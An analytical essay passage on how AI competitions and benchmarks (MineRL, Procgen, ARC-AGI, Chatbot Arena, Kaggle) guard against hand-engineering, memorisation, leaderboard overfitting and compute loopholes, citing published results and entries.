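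### Did it prevent hand-engineering?

Guss and colleagues write that the obfuscation "completely prevented teams from action shaping and feature engineering". This is true in the narrow sense that entrants could no longer delete "sneak" from the list of actions or define a command that breaks a log and places a table. But teams still shaped actions, using statistics of the recordings. NoActionWasted's choice of 150 clusters and MajiManji's special list were both attempts to give the agent a better set of actions. This is still progress, because a procedure that works on recordings can at least run on another game.

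The same paper acknowledges that the images were not disguised, because the organisers wanted to encourage research on learning from pixels. That aim was reasonable, but it left entrants with the most obvious way to use their knowledge of Minecraft. They could still write a rule that labelled brown columns as trees. Such rules do work. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, X3 used hard-coded colour masks to recognise certain blocks in the unrestricted track of 2021. In the restricted track, only code review and the changed textures in the final guarded against such rules.

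Teams could also shape rewards by hand, which the encoding did not affect. Lin and colleagues report that in the tree-chopping stage of X3's restricted entry, they shaped the reward to rise as the agent approached a rewarding state. This may have been within the rules if the program identified those states from the recordings, and the organisers, who reviewed the code, left the team in first place.

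The encoding also could not stop entrants from choosing their algorithms with Minecraft in mind. To address this, the organisers suggested training each entry on a second, undisclosed game. Their scheme makes this unusually easy because they can encode the actions of almost any game as 64 numbers, so nobody would have to change the code. In 2020 and 2021, however, they trained and scored entries on Minecraft alone.

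### Renamed problems for language models

Researchers can give a language model the same problem under two sets of names, a comparison that MineRL lacked. The concern here is that the problem may have appeared in the model's training data and that the model may be relying on familiar words, rather than that an entrant has written a rule about logs.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests language models on 360 newly generated planning tasks of eight well-known kinds, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. The model reads a formal description of the possible actions and the goal, and must return a sequence of actions, which a program checks. In the disguised version, random strings replace every name. This doesn't affect a conventional planner, which searches through possible actions regardless of their names.

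| System | Solved with readable names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best model on the readable tasks and also loses the least, but better models don't always lose less. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves fewer readable tasks than GPT-5, yet the share of them it loses is less than half as large. All of these models have successors, so the gap for current models may well be different.

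In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised problem from its structure, for instance identifying a grid with pushable boxes as the puzzle Sokoban. It did this for four of the eight kinds of task and never for the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in each half, going from 104 to 97 where it recognised the problem and from 141 to 134 where it did not. If recognition had kept its score up, it should have lost more on the kinds it didn't recognise, so this is decent evidence that the model was mostly reasoning. The numbers are small, though, and on package delivery it solved four more tasks in disguise than in plain words.

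Other tests found larger effects. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle, while leaving the best solutions unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, but *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports double-digit drops in score for nearly all models when they had to predict the output of renamed code. On the original code, some models occasionally gave the published output even after the researchers changed the input, which is a much more direct sign of memorisation than a drop in score.

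The size of the drop depends heavily on the replacement names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B's accuracy on disguised Blocksworld ranged from 0.05 to 0.47. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. When the names were random strings, the model recognised Blocksworld and translated the terms back, probably because its training data included a version of the puzzle disguised with random strings. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) also found ordinary dictionary words the hardest replacement and random strings the easiest, in a test where models had to work out the state of a game several moves ahead, though the overall decline was mild.

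A lower score on a disguised test does not directly measure how much a model had memorised, because misleading words add a difficulty the original problem did not have, and random strings take more work to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes hit its length limit, which may explain part of its small drop in score.

A model can also undo the disguise when prompted. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60% of a set of disguised planning problems, and 98% when asked to translate the names back into meaningful ones. A MineRL entrant who undid the disguise would have broken the rules, and a reviewer could have looked for this in the code. But a rule against a model recognizing Sokoban could not be enforced, because renaming leaves the puzzle's structure intact.

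## Hidden tests and how far they must differ from the public ones

To test how a system copes with an unfamiliar structure, an organiser needs a new puzzle and has to keep it hidden until the test. Hidden tests vary widely in how new they are. A new map for a known game rules out very little hand-engineering, but a programmer can hand-code almost nothing in advance for a game whose rules are unknown.

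### From new maps to new games

The smallest change a hidden test can make is to use a new random seed, the number from which a game generates its map. Guss and colleagues scored the first-round agents of MineRL 2020 on a fixed set of seeds that the entrants did not have. This stops an agent that replays a route recorded on one map from working, but a script that walks to the nearest tree trunk works as well as before.

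In the final round, the organisers also changed the textures, the effects of actions and the dynamics of the game. A rule that looks for brown columns fails when the textures change. Fixed timings can fail too, such as a script that hits a trunk for exactly 60 steps when wood now takes longer to break. Knowledge of the route remains useful, because the agent still had to reach the same milestones and an entrant could design the whole program around them. As with the new encoding, the agents could learn the new textures from matching recordings, although the entrants had not seen those textures when they wrote their code.

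The 2020 Procgen competition, which used 16 small video games with randomly generated levels, went further. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe a track in which agents could train on only 200 levels of each game and were then tested on 1,000 randomly drawn ones, so neither a person nor a network could succeed by memorising levels. The ten finalists averaged 0.48 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score, compared with 0.69 in a track with unlimited training levels. Joao Schapke's entry fell from second with unlimited levels to eighth with 200, while the team MSRL rose from seventh to second.

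Procgen's designers argued in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the variety of its levels makes it a good test of generalisation. The competition added four new games (caterpillar, gemjourney, hovercraft and safezone) that the entrants never saw, so a rule about one particular game was useless in this test. All Procgen games share the same screen format and controls, so the organisers could run a team's training code unchanged on the new games.

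Knowledge of Procgen games in general still helps. The winning team, TRI, gave its agents a penalty of 0.1 for doing nothing. This is the kind of reward shaping that MineRL banned, and it makes sense in any game where standing still wastes time. MSRL took a standard algorithm, penalised large network weights and tuned the settings heavily. It scored 0.53, against 0.20 for the organisers' version of the same algorithm. Some of those settings may suit Procgen better than games in general, and testing on four more Procgen games can't detect that.

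The hidden games made up half of the score in the first two rounds but 20% in the final, which weighted all 20 games equally. In the final, an entry that gained 0.1 on every public game and lost 0.3 on every hidden one would still have raised its total.

### The ARC puzzles and games

MineRL and Procgen tested training code on something new. ARC Prize tests finished systems on tasks that neither the systems nor their developers should have seen before. The competition has used three formats.

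| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid | The same, with rules that take several steps | Play a game without instructions |
| Grid | Up to 30 by 30, 10 colours | The same | 64 by 64, 16 colours |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7 minutes per attempt |
| Public and hidden tasks | 100 hidden tasks in the competition set | About ten public tasks for each private one | 25 public games, 110 hidden |

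A rule in the first two formats might be to recolour the largest shape or continue a pattern behind an obstacle. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must work out the goal. On each turn it sees the grid and presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes its last move, though not every game offers all of these actions. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

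Of the 110 hidden games, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The foundation runs companies' models on the semi-private games over the internet, so the companies' servers receive the games, and some material could leak. It keeps the fully private games for the competition, where, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, programs have no internet access during the evaluation.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test of whether two games are different enough. The developers compare the length of a single program that solves both games with the combined length of two programs that each solve one. If the single program is at least 50% shorter, the games are probably too similar.

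Suppose each separate solver has 200 lines. The pair fails if a program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both games, because the second game would then need almost no extra code. If the solvers share 80 lines, the joint program has 320 lines, only 20% fewer than the original 400, so the pair passes. The test catches near-copies but allows a fair amount of overlap. It also depends on how well programmers can find short programs, since nobody can compute the shortest one.

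Otherwise, the foundation relies on its designers, who gave the hidden games many mechanics that the public ones lack. One designer, Lukas Donkers, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that training on the 25 public games probably won't help much with the hidden ones, because they are too different. An entrant can still build into a system the basic notions that all the games use, such as objects that persist and collide.

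To show how little a public score means, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. The program has no recordings to replay on hidden games. The foundation therefore keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

More capable systems raise the same doubt less obviously. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that language models that write and run code as they play achieve near-perfect results on the public games. The researchers conclude only that these agents have saturated the public set. Two of the models, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol, came out after the games did and may have been trained on material about them. The researchers withheld the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model might still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves. *Executable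 World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent with no code for particular games, but its developers built it mostly while watching it play one public game, ls20. They write that only the private games can directly test how well it generalises.

Even so, a drop in scores from public to hidden games would be hard to interpret, because the foundation made the hidden games more difficult as well as different. To measure the effect of novelty alone, it would need some hidden games as easy as the public ones.

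### Counting actions against a first-time player

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by how many actions it needs, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The measure is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For level $l$, let $a_l$ be the agent's number of actions and $h_l$ the human baseline. The level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, scores

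$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The final score is the average over all games. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent for unknown environments, gives the formula in this form. (The foundation's own paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.32 and contradicts its statement that the maximum is 115%.)

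If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent also takes 10, it scores 100% for the level. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 it scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. In a game with six levels, the weights 1 to 6 add up to 21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and then gets stuck scores $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/21$, or 33%. An agent that finishes the whole game with ten times the human number of actions scores 1%, less than the 4.8% it would get for matching the baseline on the first level and stopping there.

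RHAE penalizes trial and error heavily because every attempt in the game uses an action, while reasoning and tool calls use none. Squaring increases the penalty. An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where a person takes 10 scores 1%, while a linear score would give it 10%. In its official tests of companies' models, the foundation also stops an agent at five times the human count, so the agent would get 50 actions on that level and score nothing if it had not finished by then.

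In a 2025 trial contest with three public and three hidden games, the winning agent searched for solutions by learning which actions changed the screen and trying those. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists 255,964 actions for the 18 levels the agent completed, and in it ARC Prize acknowledges that some of the games were too easy to solve by random search. The foundation now tests games with random play before accepting them, and aims for levels that a random player solves less than once in 10,000 tries. It makes exceptions for opening levels, such as the first level of ls20, which a random player solves once in 355 tries.

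The human baseline on each level was originally the second-best tester's result. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because on at least one level a player could not know at the start which choice led to the shortest route. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, which added about half a percentage point to scores. *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the baseline as the upper median, so if four testers complete a level, the third-best sets it. Testers who gave up do not count, so on difficult levels the agent is compared with the more able players. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two testers finished each one, but only 2 of 14 finished the public game bp35.

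The testers' move counts include the moves they spent finding out how the game works. An agent that already knows the game can skip those moves and will look like a very fast learner. RHAE therefore measures learning only if the game is new to the agent, which secrecy alone doesn't guarantee.

### Practising on generated lookalikes

An entrant can prepare for a kind of task without ever seeing the hidden examples. In the first ARC contest, in 2020, engineers had a good idea of which operations the makers of grid puzzles tend to use. They wrote libraries of these operations by hand and had a program search through combinations of them. The best entry solved about 20% of the 100 hidden puzzles, but different entries solved different puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that when the organisers later pooled all the entries, they found that 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one team,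 always with some version of this method.

Later teams put the same knowledge into training data. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes re-arc, a set of generators that produce unlimited new puzzles using the rules of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, trained its model on 3.26 million augmented samples.

A company with a strong model can automate all of this. The foundation outlines a loop in which the model invents and solves puzzles, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning it produced. After a few million puzzles, most hidden ones will resemble something the model has practised. In Chollet's ratio, this raises experience and lowers generalisation difficulty, even though every hidden puzzle is still secret.

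The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, without being prompted. This is weak evidence of mass training on generated puzzles, because a model could pick up the code from public discussions and software. A more direct check would shuffle the numbers in the hidden puzzles and see whether the score falls. A sharp fall would suggest reliance on the familiar format, but a stable score would not rule out such training, since shuffling colours is also a common way to produce extra training puzzles.

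The foundation tries to make lookalike games less useful in ARC-AGI-3 by keeping the hidden games very different from the public ones. It also wants to limit its official leaderboard to systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. But a company could hire its own game designers and train on thousands of their games, and the foundation can't inspect the training data. The best protection is probably the cost of inventing games that happen to share mechanics with the hidden ones, and that cost will fall as models get better at designing games.

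### How scores give away a hidden test

Entrants can also learn about a hidden test by submitting to it many times. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with a contest in which the hidden answers are a list of zeros and ones. The entrant submits random lists, which score about 50%, and keeps those that score slightly higher by luck. The entrant then submits a new list that gives, for each item, the answer most of the kept lists gave. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, so the majority answers match them noticeably more often.

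By a rough calculation, scoring 400 random lists against 4,000 hidden answers would let an entrant raise their score to about 57%. The entrant would still score 50% on fresh data, having learned nothing about the problem. In general, the false gain grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of hidden answers.

The usual defence is to limit how often people may submit. ImageNet, an image recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when one account would have been allowed about 48 submissions. According to the ImageNet (2015) notice, the team could pick the best of many nearly identical versions and choose what to work on next based on what did well on the test.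 The organisers said the results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. The team called the breach a mistake and apologised.

Blum and Hardt propose giving entrants less information instead of fewer attempts. Their Ladder method reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the best error rate so far is 0.30 and the margin is 0.01. If the next submission has an error rate of 0.295, the Ladder still reports 0.30, so the entrant can't tell whether the change helped slightly or did harm. If the error rate is 0.288, the Ladder reports 0.29, because it also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin.

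The attack with random lists now fails, because it needs to know which lists were slightly lucky. For a suitable margin, Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best reported score is very likely to stay within a constant multiple of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions increases this bound by only about 11%, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ becomes ten times as large. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the results of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions, the ranking hardly changed, so honest entrants seem to lose little under the method except feedback on small improvements.

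The guarantee assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If one entrant had 30 accounts, the organiser would need about 30 times as many hidden answers, so even the Ladder needs an enforced rule on accounts.

### How much this happens in ordinary contests

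Honest entrants seem to overfit far less than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides the hidden answers into two parts. Entrants see their score on the first part throughout the contest, but they see their score on the second, which decides the winner, only at the end. If they had fitted their programs to the first part, they should have scored clearly worse on the second. For the best submissions, the difference was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy, and in most contests the two scores agreed closely.

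Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that an entrant who only checks whether the latest version scores well above the previous best ignores small fluctuations, as the Ladder does. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar result for ImageNet by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test photographs and found that models kept nearly the same order on them despite years of reuse of the old ones.

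This is more reassuring about large tests than about ARC. The exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found included contests with very small tests, one with 500 examples in total and another with 418. ARC-AGI-1 had 100 hidden puzzles, and the organisers of four successive contests reported about 10,000 scores on them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that teams could infer features of the hidden puzzles from how the score moved when they changed their programs. It is hard to measure how much this happened by comparing public and hidden scores, because the public evaluation puzzles were generally easier.

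The foundation responded by using one hidden set for scores during the contest and another for the final ranking. This matters at the scale of these contests, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025 alone. In the small trial contest for ARC-AGI-3, entrants got no feedback from the hidden games. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, the organisers used the public games and their own judgement to select entries, then ranked those on the hidden games.

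The other exceptions in the Kaggle data came from how organisers had divided the hidden answers in two. In a contest on brain recordings, for instance, the two parts came from different people. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that such differences between data sets may be a more pressing problem than repeated submissions. Their comparison can't show how a system would do on a different kind of task, because in most of the contests both parts came from the same source.

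### Publishing only the best attempt

A test that changes constantly has no fixed list of answers to learn, but it can still be gamed. Chatbot Arena is close to such a test. Visitors type in whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

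Selecting the best result raises a rating even if the versions are equally good, because every rating is partly luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. That gap is within the margin of error, but a company that can discard the lower rating still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Procgen's organisers had allowed a mild form of this selection by taking each finalist's best score from three runs.

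Companies can also use the Arena's questions as training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited. Visitors ask new questions each day, but these are evidently similar enough to the old ones for training on the old ones to improve results, as with the generated ARC puzzles.

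Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained about how it treated the company's models. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes several of the claims and argues that the selection bias vanishes quickly as new votes come in. LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. New votes will correct a rating that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the company chose a version whose style Arena visitors like, since later visitors will presumably like it too.

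## Retraining entries under limits on compute and data

Companies that enter the Arena submit finished models, and outsiders cannot see how much training went into them. In the MineRL finals, teams instead submitted the program that trains an agent. The organisers ran it from scratch on their own machines and scored the resulting agent. Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) explain in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* that this ranks teams by how well their learning procedure works.

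### What eight million steps allow

In the first round of 2020, teams trained their own agents and submitted them. For the final, they submitted only their code. The evaluation server ran this code to train agents on altered versions of the human recordings and Minecraft until the code had used up its allowance.

The recordings of human play had to match the altered game, or imitation learning would have been useless. Houghton and colleagues report that they had stored the players' actions, so they could replay them in a game with new textures and record the result without asking people to play again. In 2021 the organisers also ran Minecraft in a separate container, which kept the entrants' code out of the game's program.

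In 2020, retraining was limited to 8 million steps of play and four days on one NVIDIA P100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Guss and colleagues considered the upper end of what a consumer might own. They put 8 million steps at about 114 hours of play, although at 20 steps a second it comes to about 111. A full episode lasts 18,000 steps, so an agent could play about 444 full episodes, or more episodes if it often died early.

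The cap on frames leaves an agent little practice at this task. A half-trained agent that made an iron pickaxe once in 200 episodes would get the 256-point reward about twice in its whole training, which is hardly enough to learn what led to it. The human recordings contain 60 million frames, more than seven times as many as the agent could collect itself, so the cap pushed teams strongly towards imitation.

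The time limit was tight too. To use all 8 million steps in four days, a program had to average 23 steps a second, including all the computation for learning, which is faster than the 20 steps a second at which a person plays. In 2021 the organisers kept the step and time limits but switched to the K80, an older and slower GPU. JBR_HSE trained separate policies on stretches of the recordings and then a controller to choose among them. The team found that longer stretches gave better policies but left less of the budget for the controller. Kanervisto and colleagues give this trade-off as the main reason for the team's modest score.

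The Procgen competition of 2020 also allowed 8 million steps of practice in each game. But most attempts at a Procgen level end within 1,000 steps, so the same cap gave an agent thousands of attempts instead of a few hundred. A cap on steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent can expect to receive a reward.

Retraining takes the organisers a lot of computing time. In 2019 they invited only the ten best teams from the first round and gave each up to five attempts. That meant as many as 50 training runs, and each could last several days.

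### What a successful rerun proves

If the retrained agent plays well, the submitted code can produce an agent of that quality within the limits. The organisers start without the team's weights (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns), so the result cannot depend on extra training stored in those weights or on corrections the team made by hand to the finished agent. Both are common problems in ordinary contests, where a published method may not reproduce the winning agent.

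Houghton and colleagues also write that retraining prevents entrants from using their knowledge of Minecraft to hand-craft policies. This claim is too strong, because a script needs no training and retraining leaves it unchanged, though the changed textures may break it or a reviewer may spot it. Later in the same paper, they make the weaker and more defensible claim that retraining on new textures limits the use of such knowledge.

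The rerun also does not start entirely from scratch. In 2021 the third-placed team, SneakySquids, began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text from the web, and trained it to predict the actions of human players. It learned faster and scored higher than similar networks with random starting weights. The rules allowed this because GPT-2 was public and had not been trained on Minecraft, but the four-day limit did not include the computing used to train GPT-2 originally.

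A larger gap is that the limits don't cover experiments a team runs before submitting its code. Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to its settings, and the rules let a team try as many combinations as it can afford. Suppose it tries 300, each with a full training run. The search uses 2.4 billion steps and 1,200 days of GPU time, but the organisers count only the 8 million steps and four days of a single run. For comparison, the winner of the unrestricted track in 2021 trained its agent on 2.5 billion steps. A company with 100 GPUs could finish the search in 12 days, while a student with one would need more than three years.

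The same goes for design choices. WinOrGoHome, second in the restricted track of 2021, started from the code that NoActionWasted had published the year before and raised its score from 12.79 to 22.97. Among other changes, the team added the current reward to the agent's input, so that it could distinguish the stages of the task, and emphasised recorded moments when the encoded inventory changed. These are sensible ideas, and some would work in other games, but people found them by spending two years on the diamond task. The organisers' rerun discards what the network learned in that time but keeps the design choices that came from what people learned. Guss and colleagues had complained that contests held over several years tend to reward growing knowledge of the domain.

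A single rerun is also a noisy measurement. SneakySquids scored 22.54 with its own agent in the first round and 14.35 after retraining. The organisers had changed the game in between, so the drop may be due to that or to an unlucky run. They used each team's highest score over all its submissions, which reduces the effect of bad luck but favours teams that submit more often.

### ARC Prize starts the clock at the test

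The ARC Prize competitions on Kaggle also limit compute, but only while a system works on the hidden tasks. Beforehand, entrants may train for as long as they like on any data and hardware. They then upload the finished system, and Kaggle runs it.

| Year | Test | Limit for one run | Best eligible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | One P100, 12 hours | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s, 12 hours | 24.03% |
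| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s, 12 hours | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | One RTX PRO 6000, 9 hours | 72.56% |

Each run on ARC-AGI-2 covers all 240 hidden puzzles and allows an average of three minutes per puzzle. The public leaderboard shows only the score on the 120 semi-private puzzles.

Entries run without internet access, which *ARC-AGI-2* explains as a guard against leaks. This also excludes commercial models available only online, so entrants must use models they can download. ARC Prize requires winners to release their own code under a licence that lets anyone use it freely, and any outside code must at least have an open-source licence.

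In 2024 the team MindsAI had the highest private score, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it kept its code closed. Since 2025, teams have had to publish their code before they learn their private score, so they can no longer see their final result before deciding whether the prize is worth disclosing their method.

These contests have no rule like MineRL's ban on hand-engineering. The agent Reki, which ARC Prize placed second in a mid-year ranking for ARC-AGI-3, had hardcoded rules that directed some of its clicks towards small, button-like shapes in rare colours. This would have clearly violated MineRL's rules, as would a bonus for approaching trees. The organisers here rely on the hidden games to keep such rules from helping, with some success. Tufa Labs, which came first, reported that hand-crafted tools had made its agent worse and that its gains came from better models and from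 letting the agent see images. The third-placed entry did best with all of its extra components switched off.

### From hand-written operations to large open models

A search through combinations of hand-written operations won the 2020 contest with about 20%, and some researchers still use this approach. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a 2026 solver without any neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 winner's system, it scored 31.53% on Kaggle. That is 2.57 points above the 28.96% average that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports for the released 2025 model alone. Scores for identical versions of that model had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the gain could easily be luck.

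The breakthrough of 2024 was test-time training, in which a network continues to be trained during the test. The winning team, the ARChitects, started with a language model they had trained to write grids as text. For each hidden puzzle, their program trained the model further on the puzzle's own example pairs. A common way to do this is to set one pair aside, train the model to produce that pair's output from the remaining pairs, and repeat with rotated or recoloured copies. The program then generated several candidate answers and picked the one to which the model still assigned a high probability when the puzzle was rotated or flipped.

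NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won in 2025 with 24.03% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team combined test-time training with a large set of synthetic puzzles, using a model with 4 billion parameters.

Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same figure for Chen. Four teams passed 85%, the target ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set for solving the puzzles "within the Kaggle efficiency limits".

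The hardware and twelve-hour time limit for ARC-AGI-2 stayed the same, so the rise from 24% to 91% in one year must come from better use of those hours or from work that entrants and model makers did before the test.

### How a 176-billion-parameter model fits on four small GPUs

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. The entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from Alibaba. Frieder gives the model's size as 176 billion parameters, while *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives 125 billion for the model of that name.

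At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes, but the four L4s have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder closed this gap in several steps.

The model is a mixture of experts: each layer contains hundreds of small networks, the experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The model is fast for its size because only a small share of its parameters is active at any moment, but all of them must be in memory. Frieder therefore pruned the model by removing some of the experts, and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. At three bits, even the unpruned model would need only about 66 gigabytes. Rounding parameters this coarsely damages a model, so Frieder trained the compressed version to imitate the original's output.

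Removing parameters also frees memory, which the system uses to keep track of the text it is working on. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, whose entry used the same model, reports that cutting the experts from 512 to 384 per layer raised this working memory from 0.55 million to 1.39 million tokens (word fragments). Cutting them to 296, along with other savings, raised it to 1.96 million, which let the system work on more puzzles at once.

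That entry also shows that compression can adapt a model to the test. Its developers used records of which experts were active on ARC's training puzzles to decide which to keep. They would presumably have kept different ones for translation or legal advice. This method does not require anyone to write down any facts about grids, and no rule forbids it.

On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of Frieder's agent write and test small programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. Another agent reviews their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and scripts it may reuse. A small extra model speeds up text generation by proposing the next few tokens for the large model to check.

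Frieder also used reinforcement learning to train the model further on records of the system's earlier runs. One of the final submissions for each contest includes weights from this training. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, the system switches to these weights after six of the nine hours. Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the results.

### What the limit measures when the learning is already over

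This entry did almost all of its learning before Kaggle's time limit began. Alibaba had trained the model, and Frieder had compressed it, trained it to work well when compressed, and trained it on its own attempts. During the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, the weights don't change, and the agent keeps anything new it learns only in its notes and files. By contrast, the 2024 and 2025 winners did part of their training within the time limit.

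In Chollet's terms, the limit therefore does not control a system's priors or the experience it brings to the test. Two entries can run on the same GPUs for the same twelve hours even if one needed a thousand times as much training as the other. A high score still shows that this level of performance is now possible on cheap hardware, but it is very weak evidence of how efficiently the system acquired the skill.

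The score also depends heavily on how well a team manages the twelve hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates the token budget for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, which generates about 490 tokens a second on the four L4s, or 21 million in twelve hours. The 240 puzzles contain about 340 grids to solve, which leaves 62,000 tokens for each. That is enough for one long attempt but not two, and answers forced by the token limit were rarely right.

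The team gave every grid its long first attempt before giving any a second, and checked answers with short programs. These and other changes, including some further training, raised the score from 26.81 to 44.03, and most of the gain came from the procedure rather than the training. Good scheduling roughly made up for the time limit, since ARC Prize had measured 42.36 for the original model without one.

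The same team got a best score of 56.67 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder's entry used the same model, hardware and time limit, and scored about 30 points more on the public leaderboard. The difference may come from both more training on ARC-like material and better software, but we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed. Someone who knew only the model and the cap would have no way to distinguish the two entries, despite the large difference in their scores.

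An organiser who wanted to measure learning could require entrants to do all their training within the limit. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a system that would come close to meeting such a rule. A small network starts with random weights and trains for an hour and a half on a single GPU, using the public training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those for ARC-AGI-2. These scores are far below the winners', but the 67-cent cost includes training. As in MineRL, the design itself still came from earlier experiments, in this case on ARC.

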